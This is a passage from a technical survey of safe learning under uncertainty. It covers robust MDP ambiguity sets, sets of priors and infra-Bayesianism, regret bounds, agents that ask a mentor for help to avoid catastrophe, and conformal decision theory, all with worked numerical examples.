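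Robust planning offers a cautious substitute. Suppose designers construct the ambiguity set so that it contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, the policy's true return is at least its worst-case return over the set. As Grand-Clément notes, the policy therefore achieves this worst-case return with probability at least 1 − δ. The set doesn't have to be the smallest possible, so designers can make it rectangular. But if it is much larger than necessary, the worst-case return is much too low.

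Marek Petrik and Reazul Hasan Russel developed two ways to fit smaller sets to posterior samples in 2019. The first keeps the L1 shape but lets the posterior determine the size:

1. Draw many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior.
2. For each state and action, compute the average of the draws and use it as the center of the set.
3. Measure the L1 distance of each draw from the center.
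4. Choose the smallest budget that includes the required share of the draws.

In the L1 example, 60 observations with a weak prior and a required share of 95% give a budget of about 0.26, compared with 0.4 from the concentration bound. The worst-case value rises from 5.5 to about 6.2.

The second method's guarantee can hold even if the set leaves out the true probabilities, because the planner only has to avoid overestimating the expected next value. If it avoids this for every state and the action it takes there, it doesn't overestimate the value of the whole plan either. For each state and action, the planner therefore uses a low quantile of the expected next value across the posterior draws. In the example, the 5% quantile is about 6.8. The L1 ball gives a lower value because it also guards against errors that don't affect the value much, such as moving probability between states that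 are almost equally good.

The quantile depends on the values of the next states, which depend on the sets, so Petrik and Russel compute the sets iteratively. Their algorithm starts with a preliminary value function, fits the smallest sets that are safe for it, and plans again. If these sets aren't safe for the new value function, the algorithm enlarges them to be safe for every value function found so far, and repeats. The sets stay rectangular, so each round of planning remains tractable.

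Both methods must divide the permitted failure probability δ among all state-action pairs for the guarantee to hold for the whole plan. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, each pair gets 0.00005. Estimating a quantile at that level takes tens of thousands of posterior draws, as did finding a hypothesis with that weight. However, the draws here are of transition probabilities for individual state-action pairs, which are easy to generate without MCMC under the usual priors.

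### Whether the planner must have seen the danger

Cohen and Hutter object that robust MDP methods assume too much knowledge. The methods assume that an agent knows the transition probabilities approximately in every state. Even approximate knowledge requires exploring every state, including the failure states that the robust policy is meant to avoid. Cohen and Hutter add that an advanced agent may have to consider that its environment changes over time and can fail in new ways, which a fixed list of states doesn't allow for.

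The first part of the objection applies to sets that use the same small radius for every state and action, but rectangular sets don't have to. Grand-Clément's standard example gives each state and action its own radius, so designers can let the radius depend on how often the agent has tried the action. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, and with fewer than three observations the concentration bound from the example allows a radius above 2. The opponent can then choose any next-state distribution. It sends the agent to the worst state on the list, which lowers the worst-case next value in the example from 5.5 to 0. The planner can therefore avoid an action even if it has never seen where the action leads.

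For this to work, the list must contain a state at least as bad as the real danger. Designers can add one artificial state that pays the lowest possible reward forever and let every untested action lead there. MOReL's terminal state and Cohen and Hutter's altered copy of the true environment serve the same purpose. Like the β-pessimistic agent, a robust planner with such a state doesn't explore. If every available policy soon runs into an untested action, the planner has little reason to prefer one policy to another based on their worst-case values, and it needs more data or a mentor.

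The second part of the objection is harder to answer. A robust planner can treat an event as new only if it involves a state and action the planner has not tried. If the state leaves out the history that makes an action dangerous, as in the example of the restarted machine, safe uses of the action still shrink the budget.

Adding history to the state solves this but requires far more data. If each state records the last ten steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each, there are about a million states. Reducing every L1 budget to 0.4 would take nearly 100 million observations, even if they were spread evenly. With less data, most budgets stay close to 2, and the planner treats almost everything as untested.

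## Sets of priors, and guarantees that do not need a true hypothesis

Designers can take the worst case over priors as well as over models. Most of the guarantees so far depend on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which designers have to guess, and require that hypothesis to be in the class. With a set of priors, an agent doesn't need one exact weight for each hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism goes further by using hypotheses that describe only part of the world, so one of them can be true even if the class contains no complete description.

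### When one prior claims too much

Suppose an agent knows only that one slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and that another does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The odds may change every round for reasons the agent cannot observe. A Bayesian agent has to put a prior on these ranges. It chooses the first machine if its prior is concentrated near 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second, but chooses the second machine if its prior is uniform. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the choice depends on an assumption the agent's information doesn't support. Uncertainty that gives no grounds for a prior is called Knightian uncertainty. An agent can represent it with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

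Γ-maximin is the usual decision rule for a set of priors Γ. The agent picks the action a that attains

max_a min_{π ∈ Γ} Σ_h π(h) · R(a, h)

where R(a, h) is the expected payoff of a under hypothesis h. In the example, the second machine guarantees 0.4 and the first only 0.3, so the agent chooses the second. If Γ contains one prior, the rule is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If it contains every prior, the rule is a pure worst case over hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that natural axioms about preferences imply this kind of rule. It is easy to compute when Γ has few corners, because the expected payoff is linear in π and its minimum therefore lies at a corner.

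The least favorable prior is the one in Γ under which the best policy has the lowest expected payoff. If Γ is convex and the agent may randomize, then under mild conditions this payoff equals the Γ-maximin value, so a search over priors can replace a search over policies. Suppose a prize is behind the left of two doors with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Always choosing left guarantees at least a 0.3 chance of winning, always choosing right guarantees 0.2, and tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5. The least favorable prior gives the left door probability 0.5, and the best chance of winning under that prior is 0.5, the same as the coin toss guarantees.

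However, always choosing left also earns 0.5 against that prior, so a best response to the least favorable prior isn't necessarily cautious. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) shows that if the objective includes a strongly convex penalty on the agent's choice, the best response to the least favorable prior is unique and also solves the worst-case problem.

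### Contaminating a prior

James Berger and Mark Berliner analyzed a particularly convenient set of priors in 1986. It consists of all mixtures

(1 − ε) · π₀ + ε · q

where π₀ is the designers' best guess, q is any distribution at all, and ε is the share of the prior they don't trust. Before any data arrive, the worst q puts all its weight on the hypothesis with the lowest payoff. Take the weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 from the three-hypothesis example as π₀. Acting then pays 6.9 on average and −300 at worst, so with ε = 0.01 its worst-case value is 0.99 × 6.9 − 0.01 × 300, or about 3.8. The agent prefers to wait for 5.

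After the agent has seen data D, it can also bound posterior probabilities. Let A be a set of hypotheses, such as those under which an action is safe, and let p₀ be its posterior probability under π₀. Let m be the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over π₀. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A under a contaminated prior is

[ (1 − ε) · m · p₀ + ε · a ] / [ (1 − ε) · m + ε · (a + b) ]

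where a is the sum of q(h) · P_h(D) over the hypotheses in A, and b is the same sum over those outside A. The fraction rises with a and falls with b. The worst q therefore puts all its weight on the hypothesis outside A with the largest likelihood L, which makes a = 0 and b = L. The posterior probability of A is then at least

(1 − ε) · m · p₀ / [ (1 − ε) · m + ε · L ]

With p₀ = 0.95, m = 0.2, L = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.171 / 0.22, or about 0.78. Once the agent has the ordinary posterior and m, it only needs to maximize the likelihood once. This is routine for many statistical models but can be intractable for large classes of discrete hypotheses.

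The order of contamination and updating matters. Suppose the posterior weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 came from equal prior weights. If the agent contaminates the prior with ε = 0.01 and then updates, the worst-case value of acting is about 6.8, compared with 3.8 if it contaminates the posterior. The value is higher because the data reduce any weight that q gave hypothesis C.

The bound is weak if some hypothesis outside A fits the data much better than π₀ does. Suppose the data are 20 coin tosses to which π₀ gives probability 2⁻²⁰, and a hypothesis outside A predicts this exact sequence with certainty. Then L = 1, and with the other numbers unchanged the bound falls to about 0.000008. The altered copies from the precedent theorem also weaken the bound. Since μ_E fits past data as well as the true hypothesis μ, L is at least the likelihood of μ. If μ has a weight of 0.001 in π₀ and accounts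 for nearly all of m, the bound on safety stays below 0.01 however much data the agent collects.

### Changing one's mind whatever one learns

An agent that updates every prior in its set can later reject its own plan. Suppose it can either bet on a fair coin and win 10 for heads, or decline and receive 4. A second coin lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone tosses both coins and tells the agent only whether they match.

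Before the agent hears whether the coins match, the bet is worth 5 under every prior, so the agent plans to accept. If the coins match, the probability that the fair coin shows heads equals the second coin's probability of heads, which may be as low as 0.1. If they don't match, it equals the second coin's probability of tails, which may also be as low as 0.1. Either way, the bet's worst-case value drops to 1, and the agent declines. An agent that foresaw this would pay not to hear whether the coins matched.

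*Partially Identified Ambiguity* compares two versions of the rule for such cases. In the ex ante version, the agent fixes a complete plan before it sees any data. In the conditional version, it updates every prior and then chooses again. The conditional version is generally easier to compute, and the agent has no earlier plan to violate. However, it is equivalent to an ex ante worst case over a larger set of beliefs, in which an opponent may pick a different prior after each observation. In the coin example, the opponent sets the second coin's probability of heads to 0.1 after a match and 0.9 after a mismatch. This implies that the fair coin lands heads 10% of the time, although every prior in the original set gives it 50%. The larger set is rectangular with respect to observations, much as the previous section's sets were with respect to states.

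The paper proves exactly when this enlargement adds no new beliefs about the unknown quantity. Roughly, the ambiguity must concern only parameter values that the data cannot distinguish, and the set must allow this ambiguity separately for each group of such values. The paper recommends the conditional version only in that case.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations, and it is true if the actual distribution lies in that set at every step. For the warehouse robot, a hypothesis might fix the probabilities of how boxes slide but leave open where people walk. It can then be true even if people behave differently each time and react to what the robot did before. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one is true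 whenever a more precise version of it is.

Using sets of priors replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that some hypothesis in the class is a correct partial description of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that a class with an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world involves far more computation than the agent can perform. Kosoy and Pathak describe another difficulty when two players learn about each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy in a class may lie outside that class, so at least one player may face an opponent that its hypotheses don't include.

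Designers can always make the weaker assumption true by including the hypothesis that anything may happen. But this hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward. To get a useful guarantee, they need a true hypothesis that rules out enough bad outcomes.

Infra-Bayesianism also has its own update rule, which avoids the reversal in the coin example. Each element of the agent's set pairs a measure over outcomes with a number called the offset. The value of a choice is its expected payoff under the measure plus the offset. After an observation, the agent removes the outcomes that the observation rules out, without scaling up the rest, and adds to the offset what its plan would have earned in the removed outcomes. It then rescales the whole set, which doesn't affect its choice.

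In the example, the plan was to accept the bet in both cases. The following values apply after the agent learns that the coins match.

| Second coin's chance of heads | Offset from the mismatch case | Value of accepting | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

The worst-case value is 5 for accepting and 2.5 for declining, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that it has to calculate what it would have earned in situations that did not occur.

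Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores only the corners of its set. The update is linear, so it creates no new corners, which keeps the calculation small. If the set has a single element, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one. They leave larger hypothesis classes and decisions over many steps to future work.

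### Regret against the guaranteed value

Appel and Kosoy study how fast an agent can learn which partial hypotheses hold. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, from which it computes a reward between 0 and 1. Write f_M(a) for the lowest expected reward that hypothesis M allows after action a. The regret for a true hypothesis M is

T · max_a f_M(a) − (expected total reward)

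in the least favorable environment consistent with M. An agent with low regret earns almost as much as one that knew M from the start and played it safe. A round can also be a whole episode of a robust MDP, with a policy as the action.

A more common benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, but Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that competing with it can take exponentially many episodes when the agent never sees its opponent's actions. In their hard case, each episode has H steps and the agent has to guess a code of H binary digits, while the opponent scrambles the transitions so that only the final reward carries information. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there are at least about 2^H of them, which is about a billion when H is 30.

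Appel and Kosoy's main upper bound is

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

The coefficient dec(ε) measures how much reward per round the agent may lose, even if it chooses its actions as well as possible, because some hypotheses are too close to its current estimate to distinguish from it. β bounds the total error of its estimates, α bounds how far they overstate rewards, and δ is the failure probability for these two bounds. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and α and β grow slowly enough, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. There is still a gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret. When dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring estimation error, and the lower bound grows as T^(1/2).

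The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits whenever the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast differs from it. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor's wealth can grow without limit. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this limits the total squared error in Hellinger distance over all rounds to about 17.5.

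An extra bettor profits when the market's reward forecast is too high. Without this bettor, the market could keep forecasting 0.9 for an action that always yields 0.8, because both numbers are consistent with a hypothesis that guarantees only a reward of at least 0.7.

Appel and Kosoy improve the known bounds in two special cases. In robust linear bandits, linear equations determine which distributions each hypothesis allows. The regret bound still grows as √T, but is now proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. In robust MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their bound is H√(S³AT) up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grew as T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new rate and eight times as many under the old one. But the new bound depends more strongly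 on the number of states. With ten states, four actions and the same reward scale for both, the new bound is smaller only after about 40 million episodes, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

Appel and Kosoy say they do not address computational efficiency. Their market needs a bettor for every hypothesis, so it has the same difficulty with large hypothesis classes as the exact posterior does. For robust MDPs, they describe their algorithm as inefficient and ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret.

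### Efficient algorithms for narrower classes

Tian and colleagues' algorithm is efficient, and it applies to robust MDPs because the opponent's hidden action can be a choice of transition probabilities. The agent never tries to learn those probabilities. For each state and step, it keeps one value estimate and a probability for each action. After every move, it shifts the estimate toward the reward plus the next state's estimated value and an exploration bonus, then makes actions with poor results less likely. The computation per move grows only with the number of the agent's own actions.

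Learning separately at each state may explain why the regret grows as T^(2/3). *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a later algorithm of this kind, with fixed settings, cannot do better in the worst case. Suppose a state is harmless in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and gives a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of its loss never exceeds 0.01, so the estimates that the earlier step receives over those last 10,000 episodes total at most 100, when the true total is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier.

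Liu and colleagues' own algorithm achieves √T regret, which they describe as the first √T worst-case guarantee for such games. It works by weighing complete tables of predicted losses against one another, but it isn't computationally efficient. With 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and 20 states in total, there may be about 10⁸⁰ tables. Appel and Kosoy's result for robust MDPs has the same rate but a lower benchmark, because the opponent in their setting can respond separately to each action. In the previous section's example of a prize behind one of two doors, this lowers the benchmark from ½ to 0.

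*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the robust setting for linear bandits and proved regret bounds, but without computational guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a special case with a polynomial-time algorithm and √T regret. In this case, the possible actions (arms) and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might fix the expected total sales in two cities for a given advertising budget but leave open how those sales divide between the cities.

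The algorithm works as follows:

1. It summarizes the average outcomes seen so far with an ellipsoid.
2. It scores each arm by the lowest possible sum of the reward and a penalty, which grows as an outcome departs from those seen so far.
3. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome incurs a large enough total penalty, then enlarges the ellipsoid and starts again.

The penalty prevents the agent from rejecting an arm because of bad outcomes it has never seen. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about the outcomes that hypothesis does not determine. It enlarges the ellipsoid only about log T times. With a penalty strength of λ, the regret is about λ · log T + T/λ, so λ = √T gives the √T rate. To pick an arm, the agent solves a max-min problem, which duality turns into a single maximization with six quadratic constraints. A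 known algorithm solves this to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak proved a T^(2/3) bound, which GPT-6 Astra improved to √T using their notes.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or the ball of arms with a cube. The proof for the cube uses max-cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube represents one division, and the best arm is a corner whose division has the most links between groups.

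These proofs show that finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. In another example, the best arm is obvious once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard. Each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k people, and the opponent shows the agent a network of friendships. The observations fit every group whose members are all friends with one another. An agent with low regret would have to find such a group, which is NP-hard.

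### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Worst-case rules can forgo a lot of reward when the world is harmless, and Aryal and colleagues measured this loss for their own agent. In their test, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm can also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky.

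In the first test, 99% of worlds were risky, but the Bayesian agent's prior gave a risky world a probability of only 1%. Its median regret was about 610, and its catastrophe rate was 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe rate of 4%, and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, its median regret was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent, which pulled the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly.

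Appel and Kosoy answer the charge of pessimism by arguing that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class must earn roughly what the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees, so it exploits harmless environments too. In the test with traps, designers could add "the world is safe" as a separate hypothesis. Whenever that hypothesis was true, a low-regret agent would have to do almost as well as if it had known the world was safe.

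To find out, however, the agent would have to pull the arm that might be trapped. The regret bounds allow this because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each round or episode starts fresh, so a few mistakes hardly affect the long-run average. When a single mistake is irreversible, low regret does not replace Cohen and Hutter's bound on unprecedented events.

### Beliefs computed afresh each round

Xu and Zeevi also do without a prior, but they don't need a class of partial hypotheses to represent an adversarial environment. Their agent creates a new "algorithmic belief" each round by solving an optimization problem. The belief ν is a joint distribution over the environment and the best action, chosen to maximize

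E[ reward of the best action − reward of the chosen action ] − (1/η) · E[ KL(posterior over the best action ‖ p) ]

Here p contains the agent's current action probabilities, and η is a learning rate. The first term favors beliefs under which the agent does badly. The second penalizes beliefs that differ too much from p or that make the next observation very informative. The resulting belief resembles a least favorable prior for a single round. The agent then samples an action from p, observes the reward, and uses the posterior over the best action as its next p. It discards the rest of the belief, which lets it adapt when the environment changes.

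For a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, an approximate solution has a closed form. If the agent chose an action that had probability p, the new probability of that action is

(1 − e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η/p)) after a reward of 1

(e^η − 1) / (e^(η/p) − 1) after a reward of 0

and the other actions share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. The following table compares this with the basic reward-based form of EXP3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, at η = 0.1.

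| Old probability | Xu and Zeevi, reward 1 | Xu and Zeevi, reward 0 | EXP3, reward 1 | EXP3, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.550 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.061 | 0.232 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.000005 | 0.996 | 0.01 |

Both algorithms respond more strongly to results from rarely chosen actions. But one lucky result can make this form of EXP3 choose an action with probability close to one, so it needs an additional safeguard. The new update takes only a few operations per action.

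Xu and Zeevi prove that, with K actions and T rounds, the regret against the best single action in hindsight is at most 2√(2(K + 2)T ln K), even if an adversary chooses the rewards. For 16 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.2 per round. In their experiments, the algorithm matched Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method, when the odds of reward were fixed. It beat EXP3 on rewards taken from the gray levels of a Jackson Pollock painting. When the odds of reward for four actions followed sine curves, it tracked the changes and Thompson sampling did not.

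The approach is less efficient for richer problems, and its running time grows exponentially with d when rewards are a concave function of a d-dimensional action. The version for reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is fixed and belongs to the model class, so it again requires realizability. The beliefs also cannot serve as a guardrail's forecasts of harm, because the agent chooses them to be unfavorable to its current policy rather than to match the evidence.

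## Asking for help and calibrating caution from observed losses

An agent can have a safety guarantee without computing a posterior over world models if it has another source of information about what is safe. A mentor can supply that information by showing what to do in unfamiliar situations. The agent can also learn from its own record of losses if they are small enough to survive.

### Surviving every step

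Most learning theory allows mistakes as long as they become rare. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies irreparable mistakes, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor to show what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the probability that action a causes no catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving all T steps is therefore the product of the payoffs. If each action is 99.9% safe, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps, but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

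Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the agent's, on the inputs the agent encounters. A regret of 0.01 means the agent is about 1% less likely to survive than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas the usual goal is only that regret per step approaches zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

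### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of all steps or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. This holds even if the mentor never causes one.

Their proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides this interval into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 100 times in a million steps. The agent never asks in at least 99% of the sections, so it picks the wrong action about half the time. With this many sections, a wrong action in the proof's construction has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Half a million wrong actions therefore add up to a regret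 of 12.5, which leaves a survival probability of about four in a million.

Two conditions together rule out such cases. The first, local generalization, requires that safety carry over between similar inputs:

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. If the mentor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot should be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do about the 3.1 mm spot. The 10,000 sections satisfy this condition, so the condition isn't sufficient by itself.

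The second condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The rules "operate if the spot is larger than c" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule operates on a small spot and ignores a larger one. In the example with sections, every combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows with T. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

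### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

The algorithm follows a learned policy on familiar inputs and asks about the rest:

1. Before the first step, it builds a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. If it doesn't ask, it draws a policy at random according to the weights.
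3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes.
4. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Its weights resemble a posterior over the mentor's policies, but the agent doesn't need a model of the world. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it also doesn't need to compare values under sampled hypotheses to decide when to defer.

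The regret bound is the number of mistakes multiplied by the most risk that any one mistake can add. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each mistake happens within 0.0001 of an input for which the mentor took the same action, so by local generalization it adds a risk of at most 0.0001 · L. The bound on total regret is therefore about 0.01 · L.

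With n-dimensional inputs, the regret bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound on questions in a million steps is about 100,000 for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10. For n = 10, reducing the bound on the share of steps with a question tenfold takes 10⁴² times as many steps.

The running time per step is at least proportional to the number of policies on the list. For a class of VC dimension d, the list may need up to (41/ε)^d policies, where ε is the accuracy of the approximation. With ε = 0.0001, as in the one-dimensional example, this bound is 410,000 policies for d = 1 and about 10²⁸ for d = 5. The algorithm is therefore tractable for a fixed small d, but not as d grows. Plaut and colleagues expect that techniques from standard online learning can replace the list with a few calls to an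 optimizer.

The method was designed without Bayesian inference, which requires realizability and a tractable posterior. It still needs a form of realizability, since the mentor's policy must be in the class, but this assumption is weaker because the class only has to describe one person's decisions rather than the whole environment.

Local generalization can fail if the input leaves out something that matters. In the earlier example of the restarted machine, a dangerous restart looks familiar if the input doesn't record previous restarts. Plaut and colleagues answer that the agent only needs a way to measure the distance to stored inputs, and doesn't need L or an explicit encoding of its situation. They consider measuring this distance easier than constructing a full encoding, but it is an open question whether existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure a suitable distance.

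### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

The agent described so far only avoids catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in an MDP with some inescapable states, possibly infinitely many states, and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state.

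Suppose an agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. If it chooses the wrong action, it loses T − 1 compared with a mentor who chooses the right one. A weaker benchmark measures only how well the agent does from its present state onward. The trapped agent does perfectly on this benchmark because no action would improve its situation. Plaut and colleagues classify Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee as this weaker kind.

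The proof has three parts. First, a learner that normally sees every correct answer can learn from a random sample of them instead. Second, asking for help in unfamiliar states turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe. Third, if its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R over T steps, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) · R. The third part holds because the agent never observes payoffs, so its regret bound applies to every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition is "moving to worse states than the mentor would", and a move of this kind can reduce reward by at most about T. With a million steps and R = 0.01, the agent's reward is at most about 10,000 below the mentor's, out of a possible million.

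Both the regret and the number of questions grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say this is barely better than linear growth in high dimensions and the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting from existing data, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

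The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should pursue an application without one. An agent that follows this algorithm also can't aim to outperform its mentor. A 2019 method by Kosoy can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but it needs a Bayesian posterior and finite numbers of states and hypotheses.

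The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues think this is practical where people already supervise AI systems, as a doctor might oversee an AI surgeon. They acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and they would like to study agents that become more careful after bad but survivable experiences. For example, someone may be more careful about what they eat after recovering from food poisoning.

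### Adjusting caution after each loss

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how wide a range of outcomes to predict, so that the range contains the true outcome at a chosen rate. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the idea directly to decisions. Their agent has a single setting λ, where a higher value means bolder actions. After each step it observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates

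λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ε − ℓ_t)

where ε is the target average loss and η > 0 sets the size of the adjustments. Caution increases after a large loss and decreases after a safe step.

Suppose λ sets the speed of the warehouse robot, the loss is 1 if it drops a box and 0 otherwise, ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1. A dropped box lowers λ by 0.095, and a step without one raises it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe steps to offset one drop, so λ stays level if the robot drops one box every 20 steps.

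The bound follows from adding up the updates. After t steps,

λ_{t+1} = λ_1 + η · (εt − total loss)

and therefore

average loss = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1}) / (ηt)

The average can exceed ε by much only if λ has fallen a long way. To limit the fall, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that some setting λ_safe is cautious enough to keep the loss at or below ε. Once λ is at or below λ_safe, the next update cannot lower it. From above λ_safe, a single update lowers it by less than η. Provided that it starts no lower than λ_safe − η, λ therefore never falls below that level, and

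average loss ≤ ε + [ (λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + 1 ] / t

If the robot starts at λ = 1 and is safe at λ = 0, the bound is 0.05 + 11/t, or 6.1% after 1,000 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. A heavy robot may need several steps to slow down, so the general theorem allows K steps for the loss to fall and replaces the 1 in the brackets with K.

The derivation uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary chooses. The update takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition, however complicated the world is, but the agent still has to compute an action for the current λ, which may require a full planning algorithm.

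In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a crowded area among pedestrians whose movements came from a single video. The target was an average distance of at least 2 meters from the nearest person. A robot that ignored people arrived in 8.6 seconds but hit someone, and one with a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived. Adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts prediction ranges instead of decisions, took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at all three of its settings. It widened its ranges after wrong predictions about distant pedestrians who were not in the robot's way, which often stopped the robot. The conformal controller arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of its four values of η.

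At the smallest η, the controller hit someone even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 meters, well above the target. This can happen because the guarantee covers only an average. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also classes conformal decision theory as a method that bounds long-term average risk.

In a simulated factory, the controller set the speed of a conveyor belt without knowing how speed affected a robot's grip. Over 1,000 runs, it kept the average share of failed grasps at or below the 5% target while handling about as many items as a controller that knew the best speed for that target. In a stock-trading simulation, it stayed within its loss limit even when the forecasts were slightly worse than useless. It could not make such forecasts profitable, and Lekeufack and colleagues note that their theory does not guarantee performance. They suggest choosing the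 action with the highest predicted benefit among those whose predicted loss is at most λ.

### Losses the agent must see and survive

The warehouse robot's bound allows a total loss of 511 in 10,000 steps. That may be acceptable if a loss of 1 means a dropped box, but not if it means a death. Even as ε approaches zero, the bound allows a total loss of 11, because the robot starts at an untested speed and slows down only after losses. It could start at λ_safe instead, but with ε = 0 it would never speed up.

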